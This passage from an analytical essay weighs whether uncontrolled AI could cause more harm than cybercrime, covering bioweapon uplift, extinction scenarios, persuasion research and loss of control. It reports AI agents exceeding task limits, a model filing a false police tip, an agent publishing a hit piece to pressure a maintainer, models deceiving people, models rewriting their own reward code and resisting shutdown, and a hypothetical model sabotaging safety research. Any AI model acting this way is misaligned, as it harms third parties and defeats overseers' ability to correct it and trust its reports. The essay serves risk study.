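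The trial's age is therefore a serious limitation. It ran from June to August 2025, and participants had access to GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do. They also supplied the laboratory and materials and set the tasks separately, so the trial didn't test whether a beginner could carry out a whole project.

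Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge. They questioned models from 2024, judged the answers, and concluded that the models could already guide a motivated person. This shows that a model can give correct instructions, but not that a beginner can follow them. The trial tested beginners, though very imprecisely.

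Building a bioweapon also requires many steps to succeed in sequence. Olvera's *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* gives the example of seven steps that each have a 50% chance of working. All seven would succeed less than 1% of the time. Making one step certain raises the overall chance to only about 1.6%, so help with planning alone changes little. But if AI raised every step to 90%, the overall chance would be about 48%. The argument is reassuring only while the physical steps stay hard, and it assumes the attacker cannot repeat a failed step.

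### What the developers' ratings mean

AI companies rate their own models for these dangers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety document the company published with the model, defines two thresholds. A model has "CB-1" capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons that already exist in some form and could do catastrophic damage. The "CB-2" threshold concerns new weapons, and a model crosses it if it can replace the rare experts whom even a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

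Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* says the company treats many of its models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, as having CB-1 capabilities. This is partly a precaution, because Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident about whether a model passes. It has not found that any of the three models below crosses CB-2, but it has become less sure that none does. The June judgement comes from a copy of the system card in *Claude Fable 5*, and the September one comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1.

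| Model | Card published | Anthropic's judgement on CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Not crossed, but much less clearly than for earlier models |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Not crossed, and weaker than Mythos 5 overall |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Not crossed, with some uncertainty |

The June card also concludes that Mythos 5 without its safeguards can significantly help well-resourced attackers. The difference between that and CB-2 is small and depends on expert opinion. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, finds that Anthropic's conclusion rests mostly on tests run by people. Such tests may be more realistic than automated ones, but outsiders cannot easily repeat them.

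OpenAI's "High" rating is close to CB-1. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the rating means that a model could meaningfully help a novice with basic relevant training create a known biological or chemical threat. This rating can also be a precaution. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tightened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background.

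All these ratings are the developers' own judgements about products they sell. A company might understate a danger to avoid costly restrictions, or overstate it because it would rather be too cautious than miss a real threat. More importantly, CB-1, CB-2 and "High" all describe help given to people. Only OpenAI's next rating, "Critical", covers an AI acting without people. One of its conditions is that a model connected to suitable equipment could produce a biological threat from start to finish with no human intervention.

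The ratings are indirectly relevant to uncontrolled AI because they show how much of the required knowledge a model may have. Anthropic's filters on its public models are meant to stop people from misusing them. An agent inside a developer's own systems might run without such filters, as OpenAI's agents did during the July hacking tests, and would then have knowledge that most criminals can't get from the same model.

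### What would an AI acting alone need?

There is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself, obtained the materials, done unsupervised laboratory work to create a dangerous organism, or released one. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* says this but argues that the risk still deserves attention.

Design is probably the part of making a virus that AI can do best without people. Stanford University and the Arc Institute said in August that AI models had helped compose complete working genomes, and that 16 of the designs became viruses that infect and kill bacteria, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. But people had to make the viruses and test which ones worked. An AI working alone would need an automated laboratory that could do both and recover from its own mistakes, without anyone stepping in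 to ask what the work was for.

Materials are another barrier. The United States recently imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which would obstruct an AI system as well as a terrorist. Biosecurity experts gave the rules what Science magazine called "tempered praise". Chemical weapons require even more material because they don't spread from person to person, so the number of deaths depends on how much someone makes and delivers. Nuclear material is so scarce, and building a weapon requires such a large industry, that an AI would be far more likely to cause the use of an existing nuclear weapon than to build one.

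Robots could one day do the physical work. RAND warns in a paper on robotics that a software update might be enough to give hostile AI systems control of millions of robots. It also says that the benefits of robots probably outweigh the risks in most settings, and that existing security practices could reduce the danger if people applied them properly. The warning is about machines that may become common later. Even then, a robot that can carry boxes is much less capable than one that can do delicate laboratory work without help.

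### RAND's three extinction scenarios

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, is the most detailed attempt to work out whether an AI could overcome these obstacles. It examines whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and his colleagues doubted the value of forecasts, which often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0% and 10%. Instead, they tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat.

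RAND researchers considered three ways an AI might bring about the use of nuclear weapons, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). A government might deliberately give AI a role in nuclear decisions. An AI might deceive leaders with political disinformation or false technical signals. Or it might gain unauthorised control of the systems involved, if safeguards were weak. The researchers found no plausible way for any of this to cause extinction, because even detonating all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads would most likely leave survivors.

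The team could not rule out human extinction from pathogens, but it also could not establish that this was a likely risk. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. A combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but isolated communities would hide. To cause extinction, an AI would have to find and kill them.

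Geoengineering, meaning large-scale interference with the climate, came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Carbon dioxide would not be enough, but some industrial gases trap far more heat and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them could make the earth uninhabitable. The world makes more plastic than that by weight each year, but someone would have to produce the gases without inspectors noticing. RAND found a physical means of extinction, but says it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in using it.

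The study leaves open whether AI could cause human extinction. It found means that might be enough, but also obstacles that nobody has shown an AI can overcome. It doesn't estimate a probability. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all the necessary capabilities, perhaps without meaning to. He still opposes halting AI development and would rather reduce nuclear stockpiles, restrict the most potent greenhouse gases and watch more closely for pandemics.

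Extinction is much harder to cause than mass death. A nuclear war that killed a billion people would not count as extinction in RAND's analysis, but it would be far worse than all cybercrime. The four capabilities that the RAND team considers necessary for extinction are also less essential for causing mass deaths.

| What RAND says extinction would require | Would mass deaths short of extinction require it? |
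|---|---|
| The objective of causing extinction | No, but the AI would need some other reason to cause deaths or carry on despite them, unless they came from a mistake |
| Control of key physical systems | Yes, directly or through the people who run them |
| The ability to keep running without human maintainers | No, because survivors could keep the power on |
| The ability to persuade people and avoid detection | Partly, and perhaps only until the attack had happened |

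A nuclear disaster involving AI would require no laboratory or new weapon. If a government used AI to help warn of attacks, a false warning might contribute to a launch. The AI would not be pursuing an aim of its own, and people would have created the danger by trusting it. Preventing such an accident depends on governments leaving launch decisions to people who can question a computer's warnings.

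In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such dangers, objects to RAND's method. It sees no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods that people have already thought of. It also argues that an AI would seek control before killing anyone. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. An AI that won control by a similar show of force could then take as long as it liked to kill people.

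The objection about unknown methods is fair, but it can't be tested. One commenter on the reply asked for a concrete strategy that RAND had missed and said that switching to loss of control moved the goalposts. The Dutch comparison also leaves out that Germany had already invaded with an army that could occupy the country. An AI would need some equivalent of that army before it could force a surrender with a threat.

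### Could hired or deceived people do the physical work?

The reply to RAND also suggests that an AI wouldn't have to wait for robots, because it could steal money from a bank or cryptocurrency exchange and hire people. They wouldn't need to know who employed them, and the AI might give each of them a task that looked harmless.

An AI with money could hire people to do some of the physical work, but they would need skill as well. In the trial, about one in 19 novices completed the core sequence of practice tasks with AI help. If an AI hired 20 such novices, and their chances were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded at those tasks would be about 66%. If each also had an independent 10% chance of becoming suspicious and telling somebody, the chance that at least one did so would be about 88%. The 10% figure is invented to illustrate that hiring more people makes both success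 and exposure more likely.

Experts would succeed more often, but they would also be the most likely to recognise what they were making. An AI could divide the work so that nobody saw the whole. This would add handovers, each of which could fail, and somebody would have to notice and correct mistakes in steps that none of the workers understood. An AI that was good at persuading people might reduce these problems, but persuading someone to send money is easier than getting a laboratory to do months of unexplained work.

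Some experts already do risky work for their own reasons. Lee cites a September 2026 report in which Anthropic described researchers using Claude for experiments, including attempts to make a virus more transmissible. Some had tried to get around Claude's safeguards or hide the purpose of their work. An AI might find willing helpers among such people, but they could do much of the damage without it, so the AI would be responsible for less of the harm.

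This scenario resembles terrorism more than the usual picture of a machine out of control, and critics can reasonably classify it as terrorism. Recruits who know they are making a weapon have joined a plot. Police can investigate them, suppliers can refuse to sell to them, and one of them can inform on the others. Even if an AI has deceived them all, disease surveillance and checks on materials still apply. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money, partly to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Any progress it makes should make an attack harder, whether a person or an AI is planning it.

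The objection is right about prevention, but it doesn't settle whether the deaths would be additional harm. If every helper had been deceived and no person wanted the deaths, none of them would have happened had the AI served only people, so all of them would be additional. Arresting the helpers also wouldn't stop the AI planning the deaths, whereas arresting the members of a terrorist cell usually stops its planner.

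A better argument for treating the danger mainly as misuse is that by the time an uncontrolled AI could cause mass deaths by deceiving people into helping it, some people who wanted to kill on that scale could probably do so with the same AI, unless its developer had kept it from them. The AI would be even more useful to them than to an AI relying on deceived helpers, since they would cooperate knowingly and keep the secret. If only one person in a million wanted to kill on a mass scale, there would still be about 8,000 such people in the world.

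### The reason to kill

There is less evidence about whether an AI would have a reason to cause or accept mass deaths than about the other steps involved. Written tests measure knowledge, the trial measured laboratory work, and rules and prices give some idea of how hard it is to get materials. But nobody has documented an AI system pursuing or accepting people's deaths when no person wanted them, except in simulations that researchers designed to force such a choice.

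An AI could cause mass deaths without anything like hatred. Bengio imagines a military AI that comes to treat people as obstacles to its orders. Homeland Security News Wire raises a more ordinary possibility, in which an agent with a broad research goal, outside tools and weak supervision takes a dangerous step that nobody asked for. For example, a system looking for a vaccine might decide to make a more dangerous virus to test the vaccine against. This could kill people even if the system never intended to, and it is closer to what agents did in 2026 than a plan to wipe out humanity is. It would not reach the scale of RAND's scenarios, which Vermeer says could not happen by accident.

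The 2026 incidents are only weak evidence about lethal behaviour. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an attack that some of them had recognised as outside their task, so agents may ignore limits when a goal seems to require it. But the attack endangered nobody's life. Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1's outputs inside the company and found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of them, all aimed at finishing the user's task. After the break-ins during its hacking tests, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models will cause catastrophic harm, from "very low" to "low".

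That change reflects greater uncertainty about how models behave, and Anthropic doesn't claim to have seen lethal intent. It will be hard to learn much more about this link by experiment, because researchers can safely test it only where no one can die, and a model that accepts deaths in a simulation may do so because it has detected that the people aren't real.

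## Could an uncontrolled AI do serious harm by deceiving or persuading people?

An AI system that needs people to do physical work must first deceive or persuade them, and deception or persuasion could also do harm directly. Deception makes people believe something false, while persuasion changes their views or actions and can use true statements as well as false ones. Most cybercrime losses already come from deception, so this category overlaps heavily with fraud. But two incidents in 2026 involved neither theft nor a break-in.

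### A false tip and a hostile article

Late on 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form for tips about unsolved murders on a Philadelphia police website. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the message, which claimed that the sender might have information and recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. The page didn't describe a suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

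Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. The company thinks the model was producing example content rather than trying to fool anyone, though it says further analysis could change that view. The model left the name and contact fields blank, which fits the company's explanation, because a liar would probably have supplied a name. Whatever the model's motive, the tip could have wasted detectives' time or directed suspicion at an innocent person.

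It did neither, because the police system marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The department called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic stopped the test and later cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can show that its monitoring catches such behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip and several related cases as having had "minimal real-world impact". The tip had little impact because a spam filter that Anthropic did not run stopped it.

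The other incident hurt a particular person. In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun offered a small improvement to Matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who helps maintain the program, rejected the change. Willison (2026) describes how the agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written about him. In the post, the agent accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping" and said he had rejected the code because he didn't want AI agents to contribute. Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, calls the post an attempt to shame him into accepting the code.

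A few days later the agent's operator came forward anonymously and apologised. According to The Decoder, he said he had not ordered the article or read it before the agent published it. He did not explain why he let the agent run for another six days. Slashdot reports that Shambaugh puts the chance that a human was posing as the AI at 5%. Shambaugh thinks the agent most likely acted alone, with a personality file that was "primed for drama".

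Nobody has measured the damage to Shambaugh's reputation. He expected that people who found the post would be confused but could ask him about it, and he was less sure how other AI agents would treat it. The technology site Ars Technica then added a second falsehood by printing quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up, and it withdrew the article after he complained, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. That tool had no aim of its own, and the invented quotations reached a large audience because journalists failed to check them.

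### AI against expert persuaders

These incidents show little about how well AI can change people's minds. The best evidence on that is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues), a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, first released in June 2026. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

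In the first three experiments, participants rated how far they agreed with a position on British policy, from 0 to 100. An AI model or a human then tried to persuade them in a text chat, which typically lasted about 14 minutes, and they rated the position again. The team did not tell them whether they were chatting with an AI or a human. A control group had a neutral conversation about something other than politics.

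AI moved ratings by about 13 points more than the neutral conversation did. No group of humans came close.

| Human persuaders | Points they moved ratings | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

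The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, so they had good reason to try hard. Forty-three of them later practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the AI's lead from 6.0 points to 4.1, measured within each experiment. Among participants who had opposed a position at the start, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting that position, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human.

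The AI's advantage came mostly from speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The unrestricted AI also made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, three times as many as the restricted one. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false. An AI that made claims without regard to their truth would therefore lose little persuasive power.

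In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral conversation, talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, and talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity raised it by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect was about three times as large, but this ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

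When the team contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, participants received another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

### Why this does not show that AI could swing an election

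The researchers paid participants to read and answer messages. Voters can ignore messages from strangers, and most do not spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a stranger. During an election, they also hear from the other side, which may be using the same AI. Hackenburg and colleagues add that the number of people who see a piece of online content varies far more than its persuasiveness.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters:

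votes changed = voters contacted × share who have a full conversation × share of those who change their vote

Suppose an AI contacts a million voters and 2% of them, or 20,000 people, have a full conversation with it. Suppose also, generously, that each point on the rating scale equals one person in a hundred changing their vote. Conversations just before the election, with an effect of 12.9 points, would then change 2,580 votes, and conversations several months earlier, with an effect of 1.9 points, would change 380. Either number could decide only a very close race. Changing a hundred times as many votes would take a hundred times as many conversations, since no plausible gain in skill would make up the difference.

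The experiments provide even less evidence about whether AI could influence an institution. A ministry or a bank makes important decisions through several people who know one another and keep records. Persuading one of them may achieve nothing if a colleague has to approve the decision. The participants in the experiments also didn't know their persuaders, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI may not have the same advantage over people whom the audience already knows and trusts.

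### From one deceived person to political harm

To do harm on a political scale, an uncontrolled AI would need a goal that requires influencing many people or a few powerful ones. It would also have to reach them, seem credible, and avoid being noticed in time by the people able to stop it.

No known AI agent has pursued a political goal of its own, and the models in the Oxford experiments argued for whatever position the researchers gave them. But an agent can also deceive people while pursuing a goal that someone gave it. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude Opus 4.6 seemed more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive others when told to pursue one narrow objective single-mindedly, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). A lobbying firm might tell an agent to build support for a bill and later discover that it had lied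 to thousands of voters. The lying would be unsanctioned because the firm never asked for it. If the firm would not have lied itself, the agent would also have caused harm that would not otherwise have happened.

An escaped AI would have difficulty reaching many people, because platforms check identities and close fake accounts. In a British test, an agent invented people when it tried to deceive the reviewers of a software project, but reaching an electorate would take far more accounts. A popular chatbot already has an audience. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots each week, sometimes about politics, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that these conversations can change their views. If a widely used model acquired a political slant its developer had not intended, it would have a larger audience than any fraudster has.

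Credibility may be easier to obtain. The participants were poor at recognising false claims, so people cannot rely on their own sense of when they are being misled. Labelling messages as AI-generated may not help much either, since earlier research has not found that it makes them less persuasive. A false story gains much more credibility once a trusted outlet repeats it, as Ars Technica did with the invented quotations.

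An AI's deception is more likely to be noticed when it targets more people. Journalists and rival parties would have many chances to catch a campaign aimed at millions of voters, and the rivals would have a strong motive to look. A slanted chatbot is harder to catch because each conversation is private and may look reasonable on its own, but researchers can put the same questions to it thousands of times and compare the answers. A few forged messages to officials might escape attention. Anthropic took 72 days to find one false tip in the records of its own tests, although nobody had tried to hide it.

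People who deceive for a living already have most of what they need. Cryptocurrency investment fraudsters know what they want and have staff, scripts and ways of moving money. Governments can run influence campaigns for years. Some covert campaigns reportedly use AI to converse with members of the public, and OpenAI has disclosed that Iranian operatives used AI to plant fake stories in American media, Hindustan Times reports. Any improvement in AI persuasion helps these groups immediately, whereas an uncontrolled AI would first need to acquire an aim and an audience.

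The political effect of a propaganda campaign is harder to measure than stolen money, even when humans run the campaign, because researchers can't rerun the election without the propaganda. An uncontrolled AI could therefore do political damage that nobody could prove, and people could also blame AI for an election result it didn't affect.

Deception and persuasion alone do not seem enough to support the claim that uncontrolled AI could be worse than cybercrime. AI fraud would have to do more harm than a very large and well-organised human industry. Political persuasion by AI could in principle do more damage than any fraud, for instance by helping to start a war, but the evidence covers only short conversations with effects that mostly fade. An unintended slant in a popular chatbot is the most plausible exception, because criminals have no comparable audience. The slant would still have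 to be strong enough to change what people do and subtle enough for the developer to miss.

### Persuasion as a means to other harms

Deception matters more as a way for an AI system to get things it cannot easily get itself than as a way to sway the public. Changing an election requires persuading thousands of people, but an intruder may need only one employee to hand over a password. If 1% of employees would do so and their decisions were independent, an agent that approached 300 of them would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. Any of the others could report it, so the agent would have to act before the warnings reached somebody who understood them.

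An uncontrolled AI could also get money through fraud. The average loss in a fraud complaint to the FBI, about $39,000, would pay an escaped copy's minimum rent of $480 a day for 81 days. The AI might also need to persuade people to open bank accounts or do laboratory work. Criminals can often do these things themselves or ask an accomplice, so persuasive skill would help an uncontrolled AI more than it would help a gang.

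An AI might also try to persuade the people who audit it, a danger Hackenburg and colleagues mention. It would not need a mass audience or fake accounts, because auditors have to read what it writes. Their expertise may protect them only partly. In the experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. But unlike the participants, auditors can compare an AI's statements with records of what it did.

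## Could people permanently lose the ability to correct AI systems?

An AI system that deceived its auditors might stay in use longer than it should, but people could still switch it off once they found out. In the most extreme scenario for uncontrolled AI, which has no counterpart in cybercrime, people discover the problem but can no longer do anything about it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. This definition covers the Apollo team's strict loss of control, which is permanent, and the worst cases of bounded loss of control. Alan Turing and other founders of computing raised the same worry. Experts still disagree deeply about it, and some consider human extinction plausible while others dismiss such outcomes.

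### The argument from power-seeking

Suppose a company asks an AI system to sell as many shoes as possible. The system will sell more if it has money and computing power, and none if somebody switches it off. Resources and continued operation would also help it cure a disease or achieve nearly any other goal, so a system that plans well may seek them even if nobody asked it to. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence. In this debate, "power" means resources and freedom from interference.

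Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks the argument into premises and assigns a probability to each, so readers can see where they disagree. He tries not to assume that AI always maximises some mathematical measure of success, and he puts less weight than some other writers on a sudden leap in AI abilities. The systems he has in mind outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy, engineering and persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand their own situation well enough to plan around it. In outline, the argument is:

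1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. People have strong reasons to build and release them, although it is hard to make them safe.
3. Some of them are misaligned and seek power to achieve their goals.
4. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers humanity.
5. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term prospects.

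The catastrophe happens only if all five steps hold. If a reader gave each step a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the probability of catastrophe would be about 3%. At 90% per step, it would be about 59%. Moderate disagreements about the steps can therefore produce a very large disagreement about the conclusion.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) summarises several other versions of the argument. In Dung's version, competition explains why somebody would build dangerous systems even if everyone would be safer without them. In Ajeya Cotra's version, a model that understands it is in training learns to do what its trainers reward, and seizes power only after it has won their trust. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) also lists a similar precondition, that some systems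 know whether they are in training or in use.

The third step has some mathematical support. Uuk and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Turner and others that, for agents that learn from rewards, most possible rewards make it best to keep many options open. In a simplified example, shutdown leads to one outcome, while staying on lets an agent choose among nine others. If each of the ten outcomes has a random reward, staying on will lead to the best one nine times in ten. But developers don't choose goals at random, and real models don't pursue rewards perfectly. The proof is about ideal agents and doesn't estimate how often a trained model would resist shutdown.

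### Where critics reject the argument

Bengio and colleagues report that some experts reject the first step because they think AI will never develop the necessary abilities. Cal Newport makes a point that supports a weaker version of this objection. An agent's aim can drift, and a system that drifts would struggle to carry out a plan that takes years. The weaker objection fits today's agents fairly well, but developers are working to make agents more persistent because customers want them to finish long tasks.

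Narayanan and Kapoor object to the second step because they expect a dangerous system to fail at small tasks long before anyone trusts it with important ones. But in Cotra's scenario, a model that understood its situation would perform the small tasks well to earn that trust. They therefore disagree about whether good behaviour in minor roles is evidence of good behaviour in major ones, as it usually is for software that doesn't know when people are testing it.

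Uuk and colleagues discuss a critique by Summerfield and colleagues, who question the evidence for the third step. Summerfield and colleagues compare research on scheming AI with studies in the 1970s that tried to teach language to apes. They think AI researchers risk attributing human-like strategy to systems without good theories or proper experimental controls to support that conclusion. This is a strong criticism of particular experiments, but it doesn't show that future systems won't seek power.

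People who trust monitoring accept that an AI system might seek power, but they reject the fourth step because they expect somebody to detect and stop it. The last step depends partly on values. Bengio and colleagues mention that some people may see reducing human control over AI as desirable, and those people might not regard its loss as a catastrophe.

### Handing over control without a struggle

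People could also lose control without any AI seeking it. In passive loss of control, people rely on AI for so many important decisions that they can no longer oversee those decisions. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on national security, describes how competition could cause this. A company that lets AI make its decisions outpaces those that wait for human managers, so its rivals do the same. Soon only other AI systems can keep up. People lose the skills they would need to take over again, and switching the systems off becomes as disruptive as switching off the power grid. Armies face similar pressure, because one without AI would be outmatched. People give up control without deciding to, through a series of decisions that each save time or money.

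There is some evidence of the early stages of such a loss. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians who had used AI for several months became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. These effects are small and probably reversible, since a doctor can practise the skill again. Bengio and colleagues say it is highly speculative that such changes could add up to a breakdown across society.

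Passive loss of control also adds little to the harm to be compared with cybercrime, because people could become just as dependent on AI that never acted without permission. It may still be one of the more serious risks of AI.

Dependence could still make an uncontrolled AI more dangerous by making it expensive to stop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a faulty system running a country's freight does $1 million of damage a day. While the operator still employs people who can do the work, a shutdown costs $200,000 a day, so the operator switches the system off. Ten years later those people have left, and a shutdown costs $50 million a day. A month-long shutdown for repairs would cost $1.5 billion and take more than four years to pay for itself, so the operator might leave the system running even though it has never resisted being shut down.

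### From stolen money to physical power

Hendrycks and colleagues also describe a scenario in which an AI system takes power by force. Somebody releases a capable agent without safeguards, and it steals money as North Korea's hackers do, copies itself across data centres and blackmails its opponents. It then takes over humanoid robots, which several companies are developing for factories and homes, and uses them in a biological attack that leaves people unable to respond. After that, it has as long as it needs to rebuild industry under its own control.

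Hendrycks and colleagues, who concede that today's humanoid robots are rudimentary, call this sequence straightforward. Agents have copied models onto weakly defended machines in experiments, but nobody has shown an AI system completing any of the stages on the necessary scale. The last stage may be the hardest, because an AI that had crippled humanity would have to keep power stations, chip factories and the robots themselves working without people. If it couldn't, it would eventually stop running, but the harm to people would already be done.

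The scenario also begins with misuse, because a person releases the agent on purpose, but it shows why physical power matters. Until an AI system can defend and maintain its own electricity supply, people can cut that supply if they know where the system is running and are willing to accept the consequences.

### Damage to AI development

Even without robots, an AI system might do lasting damage by corrupting the research people rely on to make AI safe. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who puts the odds of extinction within a decade above 10%, describes this possibility in *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems*. The essay gives his personal views, which he calls rough. It concerns models about as capable as people, well beyond those that existed when he wrote it but short of superintelligence.

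In Hubinger's example, a company uses such a model to run its safety experiments, including experiments on whether the model itself is misaligned. The model has acquired a goal its developer did not intend, and it sabotages the experiments so that later models will share that goal. The sabotage immediately corrupts the test results and the company's understanding of how its models work inside. It does lasting damage to later models, because the company relies on the false results when it trains and releases them.

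Suppose 10% of models have a dangerous goal, and a test they can't game catches 90% of them without flagging any safe models. If a model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 10% to about 1.1%. But if every dangerous model can make sure it passes, the chance stays at 10% and the company learns nothing from the test. The company may be worse off than with no test, since it will probably trust the model more.

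Hubinger thinks more intelligent models pose the most direct danger of a takeover, but that the decisive mistake would probably happen earlier, around the time AI systems start doing most alignment research, the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend. Sabotaging that research would require a model to follow one plan consistently across many copies without arousing suspicion. To test for these abilities, he proposes a war game in which a fictional company must decide whether to release a misaligned model that runs its own safety tests. He doubts that anyone could build such a test soon.

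People can also sabotage AI projects, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect rival states to deter each other by threatening to do so. A state would sabotage a rival's project to make it fail, and the rival could then start again. A misaligned AI would instead want the project to succeed in producing an AI with the wrong goals. Criminals would have little reason to cause this harm, so most of it would be in addition to the harm from cybercrime.

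The damage would not be permanent if people discovered it while they could still correct the newer models. They would have a better chance of doing so if they had kept older models and could repeat the experiments independently. The faster AI develops, the more development a fault could affect before people find it. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made progress only ten times as fast, a decade of AI development would take a year. A fault that took six months to find would have affected five years' worth of development at the earlier pace.

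Hendrycks and colleagues think that fully automated AI research at top speed would probably lead to loss of control, and that people might be unable to return to a safer version. They also fear that governments in a race would accept a risk of 10% or more to avoid falling behind. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. A 10% risk is about 33,000 times as high.

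### What "weakly plausible" means

Uuk and colleagues provide the most systematic review of the experimental evidence. They assessed 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape control. Three team members rated each study on whether it measured the right thing, covered all of it, and produced results that would hold outside the experiment. A study counted as high-quality evidence if it did well on most of these criteria, low-quality if it warranted caution on most of them, and "speculative" if it seriously failed any of them.

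| Property | Meaning | Studies | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Planning and acting without human help | 3 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Making and maintaining copies of itself | 2 | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Learning the wrong goal from training that seemed to go well | 1 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 | Weakly plausible |
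| Reward hacking | Exploiting a loophole to get a high score | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knowing what it is and what situation it is in | 6 | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | Misleading people in order to achieve something | 7 | Weakly plausible |

"Weakly plausible" means that there is evidence for the property, but the evidence has important flaws. It is not a probability, and it doesn't mean that the danger is small. Uuk and colleagues also gave this label to loss of control as a whole, to summarize the eight ratings. They did not calculate how the properties would work together, because nobody knows which combination would be enough for loss of control.

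Replication was rated "speculative" because one of the two studies, by Xudong Pan's team, supported it and the other, RepliBench, provided evidence against it.

Several studies covered more than one property, so there were 25 ratings. Twenty were evidence for the property in question and five were evidence against it. The only high-quality result was negative and came from a study in which models failed tests of situational awareness. By contrast, in one of the more worrying experiments, researchers trained models on a series of tasks with increasingly serious loopholes. In fewer than 1% of cases, the models went on to rewrite the code that calculated their own reward, which nobody had trained them to do. Further safety training did not eliminate the behaviour.

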